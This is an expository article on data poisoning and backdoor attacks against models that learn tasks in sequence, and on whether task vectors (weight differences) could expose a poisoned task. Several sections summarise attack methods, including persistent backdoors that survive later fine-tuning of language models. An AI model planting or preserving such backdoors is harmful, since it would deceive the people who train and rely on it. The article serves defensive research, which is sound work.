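# Task vectors and the detection of poisoned tasks in continual learning

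## How one poisoned task can damage a model that learns tasks in sequence

A task vector is a neural network's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Researchers introduced task vectors to edit models, since adding one can give a model a skill and subtracting one can remove a skill. They have since tried using them to detect poisoned tasks. When a model learns tasks in sequence and someone has tampered with the data for one of them, that task may change the weights differently from the clean tasks, and a defender may be able to identify it by comparing the changes. The idea is new, and few experiments test it directly.

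### Learning one task after another

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, each with its own dataset, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. The trainer may lack the space or permission to keep the old data. For example, a classifier might learn to tell cats from dogs one month and lorries from buses the next. Training on the second month's pictures adjusts the weights for lorries and buses, with no examples of cats and dogs to preserve what the model learned about them. Accuracy on the old classes can then collapse, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

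A continual learner needs stability, which is the ability to retain old knowledge, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn from new data. More of one tends to mean less of the other: a model with frozen weights forgets nothing and learns nothing. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, write a common compromise as a sum that training makes as small as possible:

loss on the new task + λ · Σᵢ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

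Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier tasks, and Iᵢ estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on that weight. The number λ sets the balance between stability and plasticity, with larger values favouring stability.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method of this form. It estimates how important each weight is for the tasks already learned, then penalises changes to the important weights and lets the others change. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's outputs instead. It uses the old model's predictions as extra targets and trains the new model to reproduce them while learning the new labels.

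Neither method stores old examples. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) contrast such penalty methods with replay methods, which mix past data into the training on each new task. This data may be stored examples or imitations that a second network generates.

The difficulty depends on whether the model is given each image's task at test time. In class-incremental learning, every task adds new classes, and the model must choose among the classes from all tasks without this information. Task-incremental learning is easier because it provides it. Most published attacks on continual learners assume the task-incremental setting.

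### Sabotage and mere oddity

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change the behaviour of the resulting model. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) classify poisoning by the attacker's aim, as is common. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, while targeted poisoning changes its predictions only for certain inputs. A backdoor is a special case of targeted poisoning in which the model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes it do what the attacker wants.

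The definition of a poisoned task depends on intent, which a dataset does not record. A batch of blurred photographs may come from a saboteur or from a supplier with a dirty lens, and the pixels could be the same. Hu and Duan (2026) formalise this problem in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They study penalty methods in an idealised setting where all the honest tasks come from a single distribution. Their attacker poisons a fixed fraction of the tasks, however long the sequence runs, and shifts the average of the data instead of only adding noise that averages out to zero. They prove that for some problems in this setting, no penalty method can guarantee that the model converges on the best achievable error. The intuition is that the manipulated tasks become statistically indistinguishable from legitimate changes of task.

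The theorem is about frequent attacks, so it does not rule out catching one bad task in a long sequence, and Hu and Duan themselves treat rare attacks as possible to defend against. But it does suggest that a detector can only find unusual tasks, and that someone must still decide whether they are hostile. With the dirty lens, this distinction hardly matters in practice, because an accident of that sort does the same damage as an attack. The serious mistake is to reject a good task because it is unusual, such as X-ray images that arrive after a run of holiday photographs.

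### What a single poisoned task does

Pawlak and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on one poisoned task in a sequence. Their paper went online in 2025 and appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents. Its threat model, single-task poisoning, deliberately limits the attacker to controlling the data of one task. The attacker cannot see the model, has no access to or knowledge of the other tasks, and does not know when the trainer will use the poisoned data. For example, a company might buy training data from several suppliers, one of whom is dishonest. In ordinary training, the other suppliers' data would dilute the dishonest supplier's share, but when a model learns tasks in sequence, that share may make up an entire stage of training.

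An attacker who sees so little cannot optimise an attack against the model, so the experiments use standard image corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, at five levels of severity and leave the labels correct. The uniform attack (BASE in the paper) applies one corruption to every class in the task. The bait attack (BAIT) applies it to only half of the classes, which makes the corruption a clue to the correct label.

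The main datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. Pawlak and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and poisoned the third. They split CIFAR-100 into a first task of fifty classes and five more of ten classes each, and there they poisoned the fourth. For comparison they also trained models on all the classes at once, with the same part of the data corrupted; this is joint training, where "past" and "future" are only labels for the other classes. On CIFAR-10, with blur as the corruption, they measured these final accuracies on clean test images, in per cent and averaged over five runs:

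| Training | Attack | Past tasks | Poisoned task | Future tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, in sequence | none | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF, in sequence | uniform | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| LwF, in sequence | bait | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Joint | none | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Joint | uniform | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 | 74.9 |
| Joint | bait | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 | 83.8 |

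In joint training, poisoning severely lowers performance on the corrupted classes but barely affects the other eight. When the model learns the tasks in sequence, the bait attack lowers performance by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 points on later ones, although the data for all those tasks were clean.

Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning than in joint training. The damage does spread further in continual learning, but the total can be smaller. The uniform attack lowers overall accuracy by 18.2 points in joint training and by only 2.7 in sequential training. The likely reason is that a jointly trained model sees two blurred classes alongside eight sharp ones, so it learns to identify the two by their blur and never assigns a sharp test image to either. In sequential training, the model sees only the two blurred classes at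 that stage, so blur cannot help it tell them apart.

The bait attack restores that clue. In the third CIFAR-10 task, one class is blurred and the other sharp, so the model can separate them by sharpness without learning much about what the pictures show. At test time, all the images are sharp. The confusion matrices, which count how often the model takes one class for another, fit this account. At the end of the sequence, the model almost never predicts the blurred class and predicts the sharp one far too often, in place of other classes. Plots of the network's outputs show a slight misalignment that carries over into the later tasks, but no general collapse. Pawlak and colleagues hypothesize that the false clue impairs later learning more than a plain change in image quality does.

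The bait attack looked stronger on CIFAR-10, but that did not hold on every dataset. On CIFAR-100 with LwF, the two attacks did about equal harm overall. Final accuracy fell from 48.8% to 39.1% under the uniform attack and to 39.9% under the bait attack. The bait attack did more harm to future tasks, lowering their accuracy by 7.4 points compared with 1.1 for the uniform attack, and it used half as many corrupted images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has somewhat larger pictures in two hundred classes, the uniform attack did more harm to both past and future tasks. It lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 6.2 for the bait attack. Using five different corruptions in one task generally weakened the attacks.

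The results for EWC are mixed and give little support to the claim of "devastating" effects. On CIFAR-10, the clean EWC model reached a final accuracy of only 18.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Final accuracy was 18.6% under the uniform attack and 14.8% under the bait attack. The clean model had already forgotten most of what it learned, so an attack could do little further damage. The evidence of serious damage therefore comes mainly from LwF and a related method, learning without memorizing, which gave very similar results.

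Increasing the LwF penalty does not solve the problem either. When Pawlak and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 10, the loss on future tasks fell from 12.6 points to 7.4, but the loss on past tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. The damage also depends on where the poisoned task falls in the sequence. On CIFAR-10, poisoning the first task did the most harm, though a trainer usually has more control over that task than over later ones.

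The attack's weakness is that it must corrupt nearly all the images in the classes it targets. A task of ten CIFAR-100 classes makes up 10% of the dataset, and a full bait attack corrupts every image in the chosen classes, or 5% of the dataset. Corrupting only 80% of those images, or 4% of the dataset, was much less effective. When at least 90% of a class was corrupt, even milder corruptions lowered accuracy, but with smaller shares the harshest corruption did little. The lowest severity was harmless, no worse than the small distortions that trainers add on purpose to make models robust. Because the attacker cannot hide a few bad images among many good ones, a detector has a large group of corrupted images to look for.

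Storing old examples can mostly confine the damage to the poisoned task. Pawlak and colleagues repeated the attacks on a model with a memory of 2,000 old images and otherwise plain fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the uniform attack cut accuracy on the poisoned task from 74.8% to zero and overall accuracy by 14.5 points, but final accuracy was 0.8 points higher on past tasks and 0.5 points higher on future tasks than without the attack. The bait attack also left accuracy on the other tasks within half a point of its clean values. The memory makes training resemble joint training again, because the model sees clean images of the old classes while it learns the corrupted ones. However, the experiment's conditions favor the memory. Only one task is ever poisoned, so all the images stored when that task arrives are guaranteed to be clean, which Pawlak and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

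### Attackers who know more

In other studies, the attacker has more information and so needs far less poisoned data or does more precise harm. Liu and Ditzler targeted one earlier task by manipulating between 1% and 5% of the training samples in the last two of five tasks, leaving every label correct. On a sequence of handwritten digit tasks, manipulating 5% of the samples reduced the first-task accuracy of a model with generative replay from 87.1% to 65.7%. An attacker who had only some sample data from the targeted task, and no access to the model, did about as well (63.7%). On CIFAR-10 the same kind of attack lowered accuracy by less than three points, so its strength depends heavily on the data. In a test on digit images, none of four standard outlier filters caught more than about 18% of the poisoned samples.

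In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) showed that one poisoned task can make a model forget all the earlier ones. The attacker has access to the current model and the newest task's data, but has no data from earlier tasks and does not know which continual learning method the trainer uses. They tested five penalty methods on three image datasets. With EWC on CIFAR-100, a clean final task lowered accuracy on the earlier tasks by 5.2 points on average. Random noise in the images increased the drop to 12.2 points, and the attack's perturbation, under the same size limit, increased it to 29.1. Here, too, a stronger penalty helped only marginally and greatly reduced the model's general performance.

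Backdoors behave differently, because later training tends to weaken them. In work presented at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, Guo and colleagues planted three well-known kinds in the first task of a sequence and found that all three stopped working after two or three further tasks. They then built backdoors meant to last. In one version, the attacker controls how the model trains on a single task, not just the data for that task. In most settings, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the behavior the attacker wanted, stayed above 90% while the model learned later tasks from clean data.

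Language models show a similar pattern. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that ordinary backdoors lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of later fine-tuning, while a backdoor designed for persistence kept almost all of it. They also found that methods that protect a model against forgetting can help a backdoor survive, as long as the model stays good at the task the attacker tied it to.

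### Why validation accuracy raises no alarm

Holding back part of each new task's data to check the model's accuracy does not expose single-task poisoning. The trainer has no independent source of clean images for the new task, so the validation images come from the supplier's data and contain the same corruption as the training images. The model is therefore tested on the same kind of blurred images it learned to classify, and with the bait attack the blur even helps it reach the right answer. Pawlak and colleagues found reasonable validation accuracy on the poisoned task for all their attacks, but much lower accuracy on clean test images. On CIFAR-10, just after the baited task, the model classified 45.8% of that task's clean test images correctly, against 67.2% without the attack. A trainer who had those images would probably notice the problem, but might still hesitate because he cannot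 know in advance what accuracy a new task should give.

Nor can he look for the damage in the old tasks, whose data he no longer has. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, built an attack around this blind spot. Their attacker has the model and the data of all the tasks, and wants the model to lose one chosen task while it learns the new one normally. On a sequence of five digit tasks with EWC, accuracy on the first task ended at 60.1% instead of 90.3%. Accuracy on the newest task, the only one the trainer can check, was 96.2% instead of 97.0%. The tasks in between mostly held as well. (On a second digit benchmark, where the tasks share many shapes, the results were unstable.)

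Abbasi and colleagues tested a cautious attack variant designed to preserve accuracy on the current task. With EWC on CIFAR-100, it still lowered that accuracy from 68.3% to 42.2%, measured on clean data. An independent clean validation set would therefore expose some poisoned tasks, but not a well-made backdoor, because a backdoored model performs normally on clean inputs.

The trainer does have the model from before and after the task. Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose saving the weights before each task, measuring how far the task has shifted the network's activations, and restoring the saved weights if the shift looks suspicious.

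## What task vectors are and how task arithmetic combines them

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector and wrote it as

τ = θ′ − θ₀

Here θ₀ is the list of base weights, which are the model's weights before the fine-tuning in question, and θ′ is the list of weights after it. The subtraction is weight by weight, so a task vector has one entry for every weight in the model.

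Suppose a model has three weights with base values (0.5, −0.2, 1.0), and fine-tuning on task 1 changes them to (0.8, −0.2, 0.9). Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the task vector τ₁ = (0.3, 0, −0.1). Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on task 2 gives (0.6, 0, 1.3), so τ₂ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3).

Cosine similarity measures how closely two task vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the products of the entries are 0.03, 0 and −0.03, which add up to zero, so τ₁ and τ₂ are at a right angle.

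The term "task vector" has another meaning in research on in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Hendel and colleagues (2023) use it for a pattern of activations that forms inside the model as it processes the examples. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work on both in a single list. Here the term always means a difference between weights.

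### Negation, addition and analogy

Task arithmetic builds a new vector v out of one or more task vectors and adds it to the base weights:

new weights = θ₀ + λv

The scaling coefficient λ sets how far the weights move. (It has nothing to do with the λ that balances stability and plasticity in continual learning.) Ilharco and colleagues studied three ways to build v:

| Operation | v | Intended effect |
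|---|---|---|
| Negation | −τ₁ | The model gets worse at task 1 and otherwise stays the same |
| Addition | τ₁ + τ₂ | One model can do both tasks |
| Analogy | τ(C) + τ(B) − τ(A) | The model improves at task D, where A is to B as C is to D |

With λ = 1, negating task 1 in the example gives the weights (0.2, −0.2, 1.1), and adding both tasks gives (0.9, 0, 1.2). With λ = 0.5, adding both tasks moves the weights half as far, to (0.7, −0.1, 1.1). Changing λ requires no new training, so Ilharco and colleagues tried a range of values and used held-out data to choose among them. When they added task vectors, values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best.

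Their main experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and eight image classification tasks such as recognizing digits, traffic signs and types of land in satellite pictures. Negating a task's vector lowered the largest model's accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over the eight tasks. The model's accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size left accuracy on the targeted tasks at 60.9%, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its size. For text, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency.

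Adding the vectors for two tasks produced a model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. The best model built from all eight vectors kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a model trained on all eight datasets together.

Analogies gave smaller gains. One can improve a model on sketches of lions, without having any such sketches, by adding the vector for sketches of dogs to the vector for photographs of lions and subtracting the vector for photographs of dogs. Across four image groups of this kind, accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points, roughly the gain that a hundred labeled examples would have given.

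Ilharco and colleagues also found that vectors from different tasks were typically close to perpendicular, and speculated that this lets them be added with little interference. Cosine similarities were highest between tasks that resemble each other: two digit datasets and the traffic signs, which often carry numbers, and two satellite datasets.

However, a right angle between two task vectors is weak evidence of anything. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near zero should be expected. Only a clearly positive or negative cosine is very informative. The vectors of clean tasks already point in unrelated directions, so a defender cannot spot a poisoned task merely because its vector points in a new one.

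### Why the arithmetic works

Nothing in the definition guarantees that two vectors can be added without spoiling each other. A network's output is a complicated function of its weights, and τ₂ changes many of the weights that task 1 uses. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, formulated the condition that has to hold, which they call weight disentanglement. For two tasks with separate kinds of input, and for whatever scaling coefficients α₁ and α₂ one wants to use, it requires that the model with weights θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ behaves

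- like the model with weights θ₀ + α₁τ₁ on inputs from task 1,
- like the model with weights θ₀ + α₂τ₂ on inputs from task 2,
- like the base model on all other inputs.

Ideally, each vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far CLIP departs from this ideal by counting how often the combined model's prediction differs from that of the model with only the relevant vector. The predictions rarely differed near the base weights but differed more often once the coefficients exceeded 1, which helps explain why scaling coefficients below 1 tend to work best.

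An older explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of them:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here f(x; θ) is the output for input x, and the gradient ∇f measures how sensitive that output is to each weight. The right-hand side is the model's tangent-space approximation. If it were exact, the combined effect of two task vectors on the output would be the sum of their separate effects.

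Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying ordinary task vectors to the linear approximation of CLIP instead of to CLIP itself. With all eight vectors added, the smallest model's average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the behavior that the approximation leaves out must contribute to the result. Linearity still helped when they fine-tuned the linear approximation directly. Addition then reached 76.5%, and negation lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9% instead of 24.0%.

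Task vectors can interfere even in a perfectly linear model, because linearity makes their effects add up but doesn't confine each effect to its own task's inputs. For task 2's vector to leave the model's outputs on task 1 unchanged, τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀) must be zero for every input x from task 1. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved that, under the linear approximation, it is enough for the two tasks to rely on separate internal features, which in their analysis are the columns of the network's weight matrices. They also proved that this separation makes columns belonging to different tasks perpendicular, and they found angles sharply concentrated around 90 degrees in a pre-trained CLIP model. They caution that the right angles result from the separation and do not themselves cause disentanglement. The guarantee doesn't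 apply when tasks share features, as real tasks often do.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside the network instead of at its output. They took pairs of models fine-tuned from the same starting point on different tasks and mixed their weights in various proportions. At each layer they examined, the mixed model's activations were close to the same mixture of the two models' activations:

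f(αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ) ≈ αf(θᵢ) + (1 − α)f(θⱼ)

In this formula, f is a layer's activations, θᵢ and θⱼ are the weights of the two models, and α is a proportion between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues call the pattern cross-task linearity. It explains addition, because the combined model's activations are roughly an average of those that each vector produces alone. It also explains negation, because subtracting a task vector shifts the activations about as far as adding it does, but in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues also derived a loose version of weight disentanglement, in which each vector contributes a separate term to the output, though their theorem does not require that term to be zero on other tasks' inputs.

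The pattern was stronger with more pre-training and when the fine-tuning tasks resembled the pre-training task. Similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. Where the pattern holds, a defender can expect a change in the weights and the resulting shift in activations to carry related information about a task.

### When addition and negation succeed

Li and colleagues studied which pairs of tasks the arithmetic works for. They analyzed a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on two-class tasks. In each task, one pattern in the input determines the class. Two tasks are aligned if the correlation between their patterns is positive, irrelevant if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative. The combined model has the weights θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂.

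For aligned and irrelevant tasks, they proved that the combined model does well on both if λ is at least 1 minus the correlation, plus a small constant, and not so large that it harms task 1. Aligned tasks need a smaller λ because the first vector already helps with task 2. For contradictory tasks, no value of λ gives good results on both. A suitable negative λ makes the model forget task 2 without harming task 1 if the tasks are irrelevant or contradictory. This becomes harder for aligned tasks the more they have in common.

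They checked this with colored handwritten digits, where the model has to tell odd from even. In the aligned pair, red goes with odd digits and green with even ones in both datasets. In the contradictory pair, the second dataset reverses the colors, and in the irrelevant pair, color is informative in only one dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent on task 1 and task 2, with the best λ that Li and colleagues found for each purpose:

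| Relation between the tasks | Aim: do both tasks | Aim: forget task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8 and 88.4 | 95.0 and 50.3 |
| Aligned | 95.6 and 92.5 | 95.2 and 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 79.5 and 62.5 | 94.2 and 5.0 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model has forgotten task 2 only in the irrelevant pair. In the contradictory pair, it scores 5.0% because it answers task 2 wrongly almost every time, presumably still following the colors of task 1. Color here resembles blur in the bait attack, since both are superficial clues to the correct label. Li and colleagues did not study poisoning, but their results suggest that a task vector can carry such a clue along with the intended skill.

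### Where it breaks down, and recent improvements

Task vectors make sense only for models with the same architecture, because otherwise the weights do not correspond. Even with the same architecture, two networks trained independently may compute nearly the same function with their neurons in a different order, in which case subtracting one network's weights from the other's compares unrelated weights. All the experiments by Ilharco and colleagues therefore combined models that started from the same pre-trained weights.

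Task arithmetic also depends on pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, the smallest model reached an average accuracy of 48.5% after fine-tuning on single tasks, but adding the eight vectors gave only 5.5%, hardly better than the untrained network's 5.3%. A continual learner that starts from random weights is therefore outside the conditions in which task arithmetic works, although one can still compute its weight differences. Ilharco and colleagues also found that a high learning rate hurts combined models more than individual ones.

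Interference can persist even when all these conditions hold, and it can be hard to detect. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) combined pairs of task vectors in language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They used the separate effects of the two vectors to predict the combined model's next-word probabilities. They measured interference as the difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, relative to how far the combined model had moved from the base model. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, a coding vector interfered more with a safety vector than with a mathematics vector, by 6.0 percentage points on coding prompts but only 0.1 on mathematics prompts. They had rescaled the vectors to equal length, so vector size could not explain why the safety vector interfered more.

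The format of the prompt mattered as much as its subject. On a set of public coding prompts, the gap was 6.9 points, but it shrank to 0.3 points when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the template used for fine-tuning. The gap was 12.5 points in a chat template not used to train the vectors. A tester who uses only the fine-tuning template would miss the interference, much as a trainer who validates only on the supplier's own images misses single-task poisoning.

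Some interference between tasks is predictable. Before training two further tasks, Zhu and colleagues recorded eight predictions about which pairs would interfere more, and all eight were correct. But they based these predictions on the kind of task, not on the geometry of the weights. They cite Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), who found that simple angles between weight changes do not reliably predict interference between adapters. A detector that relies on cosine similarity alone could therefore flag harmless tasks and miss harmful ones.

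Recent methods have improved task arithmetic considerably, mostly by shaping the vectors during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update toward right angles with one another, and they report consistent gains across several ways of combining tasks. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares negation methods on the smallest CLIP model, and every method keeps at least 95% of the original accuracy on the control task. The original model scores 48.1% on the tasks it should forget. Plain task arithmetic lowers this to 24.0%, and fine-tuning in the tangent space lowers it to 10.9%. Adding Yoshida and colleagues' penalty on interference brings it down to 6.7%.

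Wang and colleagues' own method lowers it further, to 5.7%. It uses the model's total change from its pre-trained weights as a direction for further movement, and learns a separate coefficient for each block of weights. In a test that combined several tasks without labeled data, the method raised accuracy only from 82.9% to 83.9%. None of these improvements was meant to expose poisoned data, and they help a defender only indirectly, since cleaner separation between tasks would make it easier to remove one by subtraction.

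### LoRA adapters as task vectors

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many practitioners train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model uses

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a fixed scaling factor. Subtracting W from both sides leaves W′ − W = sBA. The scaled product is therefore the task vector for that matrix, and the entries for all weights without an adapter are zero. Zhu and colleagues use adapters in exactly this way: they merge them into the base weights and treat the resulting change as a task vector.

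If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full task vector for it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have about 131,000 entries, or 0.8% as many. However, the product of B and A can change W along at most 16 independent directions. Li and colleagues proved for their simplified transformer that even a rank-one approximation preserves the results on addition and negation. But each of their tasks depends on a single pattern, and they expect richer tasks to need a higher rank. When Zhu and colleagues repeated part of their study with full fine-tuning, the difference in interference between the task pairs persisted, so it was not specific to adapters.

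Comparisons between adapters should use the products rather than the thin matrices B and A, because two adapters can have different B and A and still be the same task vector. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product, and hence the model, unchanged. The cosine similarity between two products can be computed directly from the thin matrices, without writing out the large products.

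### Task vectors in a sequence

All the task vectors so far start from the same base weights, like spokes from a hub. In continual learning, each task begins where the previous one ended. If θₜ stands for the weights after task t, there are two natural differences to compute:

sequential update = θₜ − θₜ₋₁

cumulative difference = θₜ − θ₀

The sequential update is the task vector of one stage, with the weights before that stage as the base. The cumulative difference is the total change in weights since the start of the sequence. Wang and colleagues note that the difference between a model's current and pre-trained weights is the sum of all the training steps in between. Their work was not about continual learning, but the same sum applies there. If we group the steps by task, the cumulative difference is the sum of all the sequential updates so far.

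Neither quantity is quite the task vector that Ilharco and colleagues studied. Suppose, for example, that the three-weight model learns task 1 and then, starting from (0.8, −0.2, 0.9), learns task 2. At one extreme, it forgets nothing, and the second task adds τ₂ to the current weights. At the other, it forgets everything and ends with the same weights as if it had learned only task 2.

| | Nothing forgotten | Everything forgotten |
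|---|---|---|
| Weights after task 2 | (0.9, 0, 1.2) | (0.6, 0, 1.3) |
| Sequential update for task 2 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0.2, 0.4) |
| Its cosine with the update for task 1 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Cumulative difference after task 2 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) |
| Its cosine with the update for task 1 | 0.65 | 0 |

Both tasks are clean, and their separately trained vectors are at right angles. Yet the cosine similarity between the two sequential updates can be 0 or −0.65, depending only on how much the model forgets. The cosine is negative when the second update undoes the first while also encoding the new task. A defender who treats a strongly negative cosine as a sign of sabotage might therefore mistake ordinary forgetting for an attack.

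The starting point matters in other ways too. A task that resembles an earlier one may produce a small update because the model already does it well, whereas the same data would have moved the weights much further at the beginning of the sequence. Penalty methods such as EWC restrict weight changes on every task except the first. The same weight change can also affect the output differently at different points, because the gradient in the tangent-space formula depends on the starting weights.

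Class-incremental learning raises a further difficulty because each task usually adds output weights, which have no earlier values to subtract. Ilharco and colleagues avoided this by using models that need no new weights for a new task. A defender would have to compare only the weights that exist throughout the sequence of tasks.

To avoid the different starting points, one can train on each new task twice, once in the sequence and once from a saved copy of θ₀ on that task alone. The runs from θ₀ would give task vectors with a common base, comparable in the sense of the 2022 experiments. But this doubles the amount of training, and it measures how the data would change the original model instead of how they changed the current one.

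The cumulative difference also has a common base and requires no extra work, but it mixes all the tasks together. If the third of ten tasks contains poisoned data, that task's update is part of every cumulative difference from then on and may make a clean eighth task look suspicious. A sequential update at least covers only the training on its own task, so it is the more natural place to look for the effect of poisoned data.

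## How poisoned data changes a task vector

Training moves a model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the training data. Manipulated data changes that direction and so changes the task vector. For a single training step, a short calculation gives the change and shows roughly how large it is compared with the ordinary differences between clean training runs.

### One training step

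The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way, and the learning rate η scales the step. If a share p of a task's examples is poisoned, the average loss is (1 − p) times the loss on the clean examples plus p times the loss on the poisoned ones. The gradient splits in the same proportions, so one step on the whole dataset gives

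τ = −η [(1 − p) g_clean + p g_poison]

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients on the clean and the poisoned examples. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) derive the general form of this equation in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. They show that when gradient descent computes each update from the full dataset, the task vector after one epoch (one pass through the data) is exactly minus the learning rate times the gradient.

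In a task sequence, the formula gives the sequential update if the gradients are taken at the weights left by the previous task. The penalties in EWC and LwF do not affect this first step. When the task begins, the model has not yet moved away from its old weights or outputs, so each penalty is at its minimum and has zero gradient. The penalties begin to constrain the model at the second step.

The simplest case has two gradients of equal length at a right angle. That is a reasonable picture of a backdoor: *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified the right angle between the backdoor's gradient and the ordinary task's gradient as a key characteristic of such attacks. The tangent of the angle by which the poison turns the update is then p / (1 − p):

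| Poisoned share p | Length compared with the clean update | Angle to the clean update | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.6° | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 3.0° | 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 14.0° | 0.970 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 45.0° | 0.707 |

If the poison gradient is r times as long as the clean one, the tangent becomes r · p / (1 − p). The ratio r can be large when the attacker changes labels. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 95%. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error that training passes back through the network is the predicted probabilities minus the label. This is (−0.05, 0.05) for a clean example and (0.95, −0.95) for one with the wrong label, which is 19 times as large. If the gradients keep that ratio, poisoned examples that make up 5% of the data contribute as much as the other 95%. They turn the update by 45° instead of 3° and make it about 34%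 longer than the clean update.

The ratio r depends on how accurate the model is on the task at the start. A model that performs at chance on a two-class task has equal error on correct and incorrect labels, so r starts near 1 and grows as the model learns the clean examples. An attacker can also increase r directly. The one-poison attack makes a single training example strong enough to steer the gradient, so an attack can be strong even when p is tiny.

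The formula fits the image corruptions used in single-task poisoning less well. Their labels are correct, and a blurred cat still looks somewhat like a sharp one, so the clean and poisoned gradients probably have much in common. But p is the poisoned share of the task, not of the whole dataset, so it is about 50% in the bait attack. The clean images in that attack all come from the uncorrupted classes, so their gradient is not the gradient of the complete clean task. In the uniform attack, p is 100% and the clean term disappears, so the attack turns the update by the angle between the gradients on blurred and sharp versions of the same images.

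### What changes over many steps

Real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. With plain gradient descent the task vector is the sum of all of them:

τ = −η Σⱼ [(1 − p) g_clean(θⱼ) + p g_poison(θⱼ)]

where θⱼ is the list of weights before step j. The one-step account replaces every θⱼ with the starting weights. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues prove that the resulting error is of second order in the learning rate, meaning that halving η cuts it to roughly a quarter for the same number of steps. The error depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

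Their main theorem is that adding the one-epoch vectors of several tasks gives the same weights as one step of training on all the tasks together. Over more epochs, the two results differ only by terms of second and higher order. By the same reasoning, if the clean and the poisoned examples count as two tasks, training on the mixture is approximately the same as adding a vector for the clean task and a vector for the poison, each weighted by its share of the mixture.

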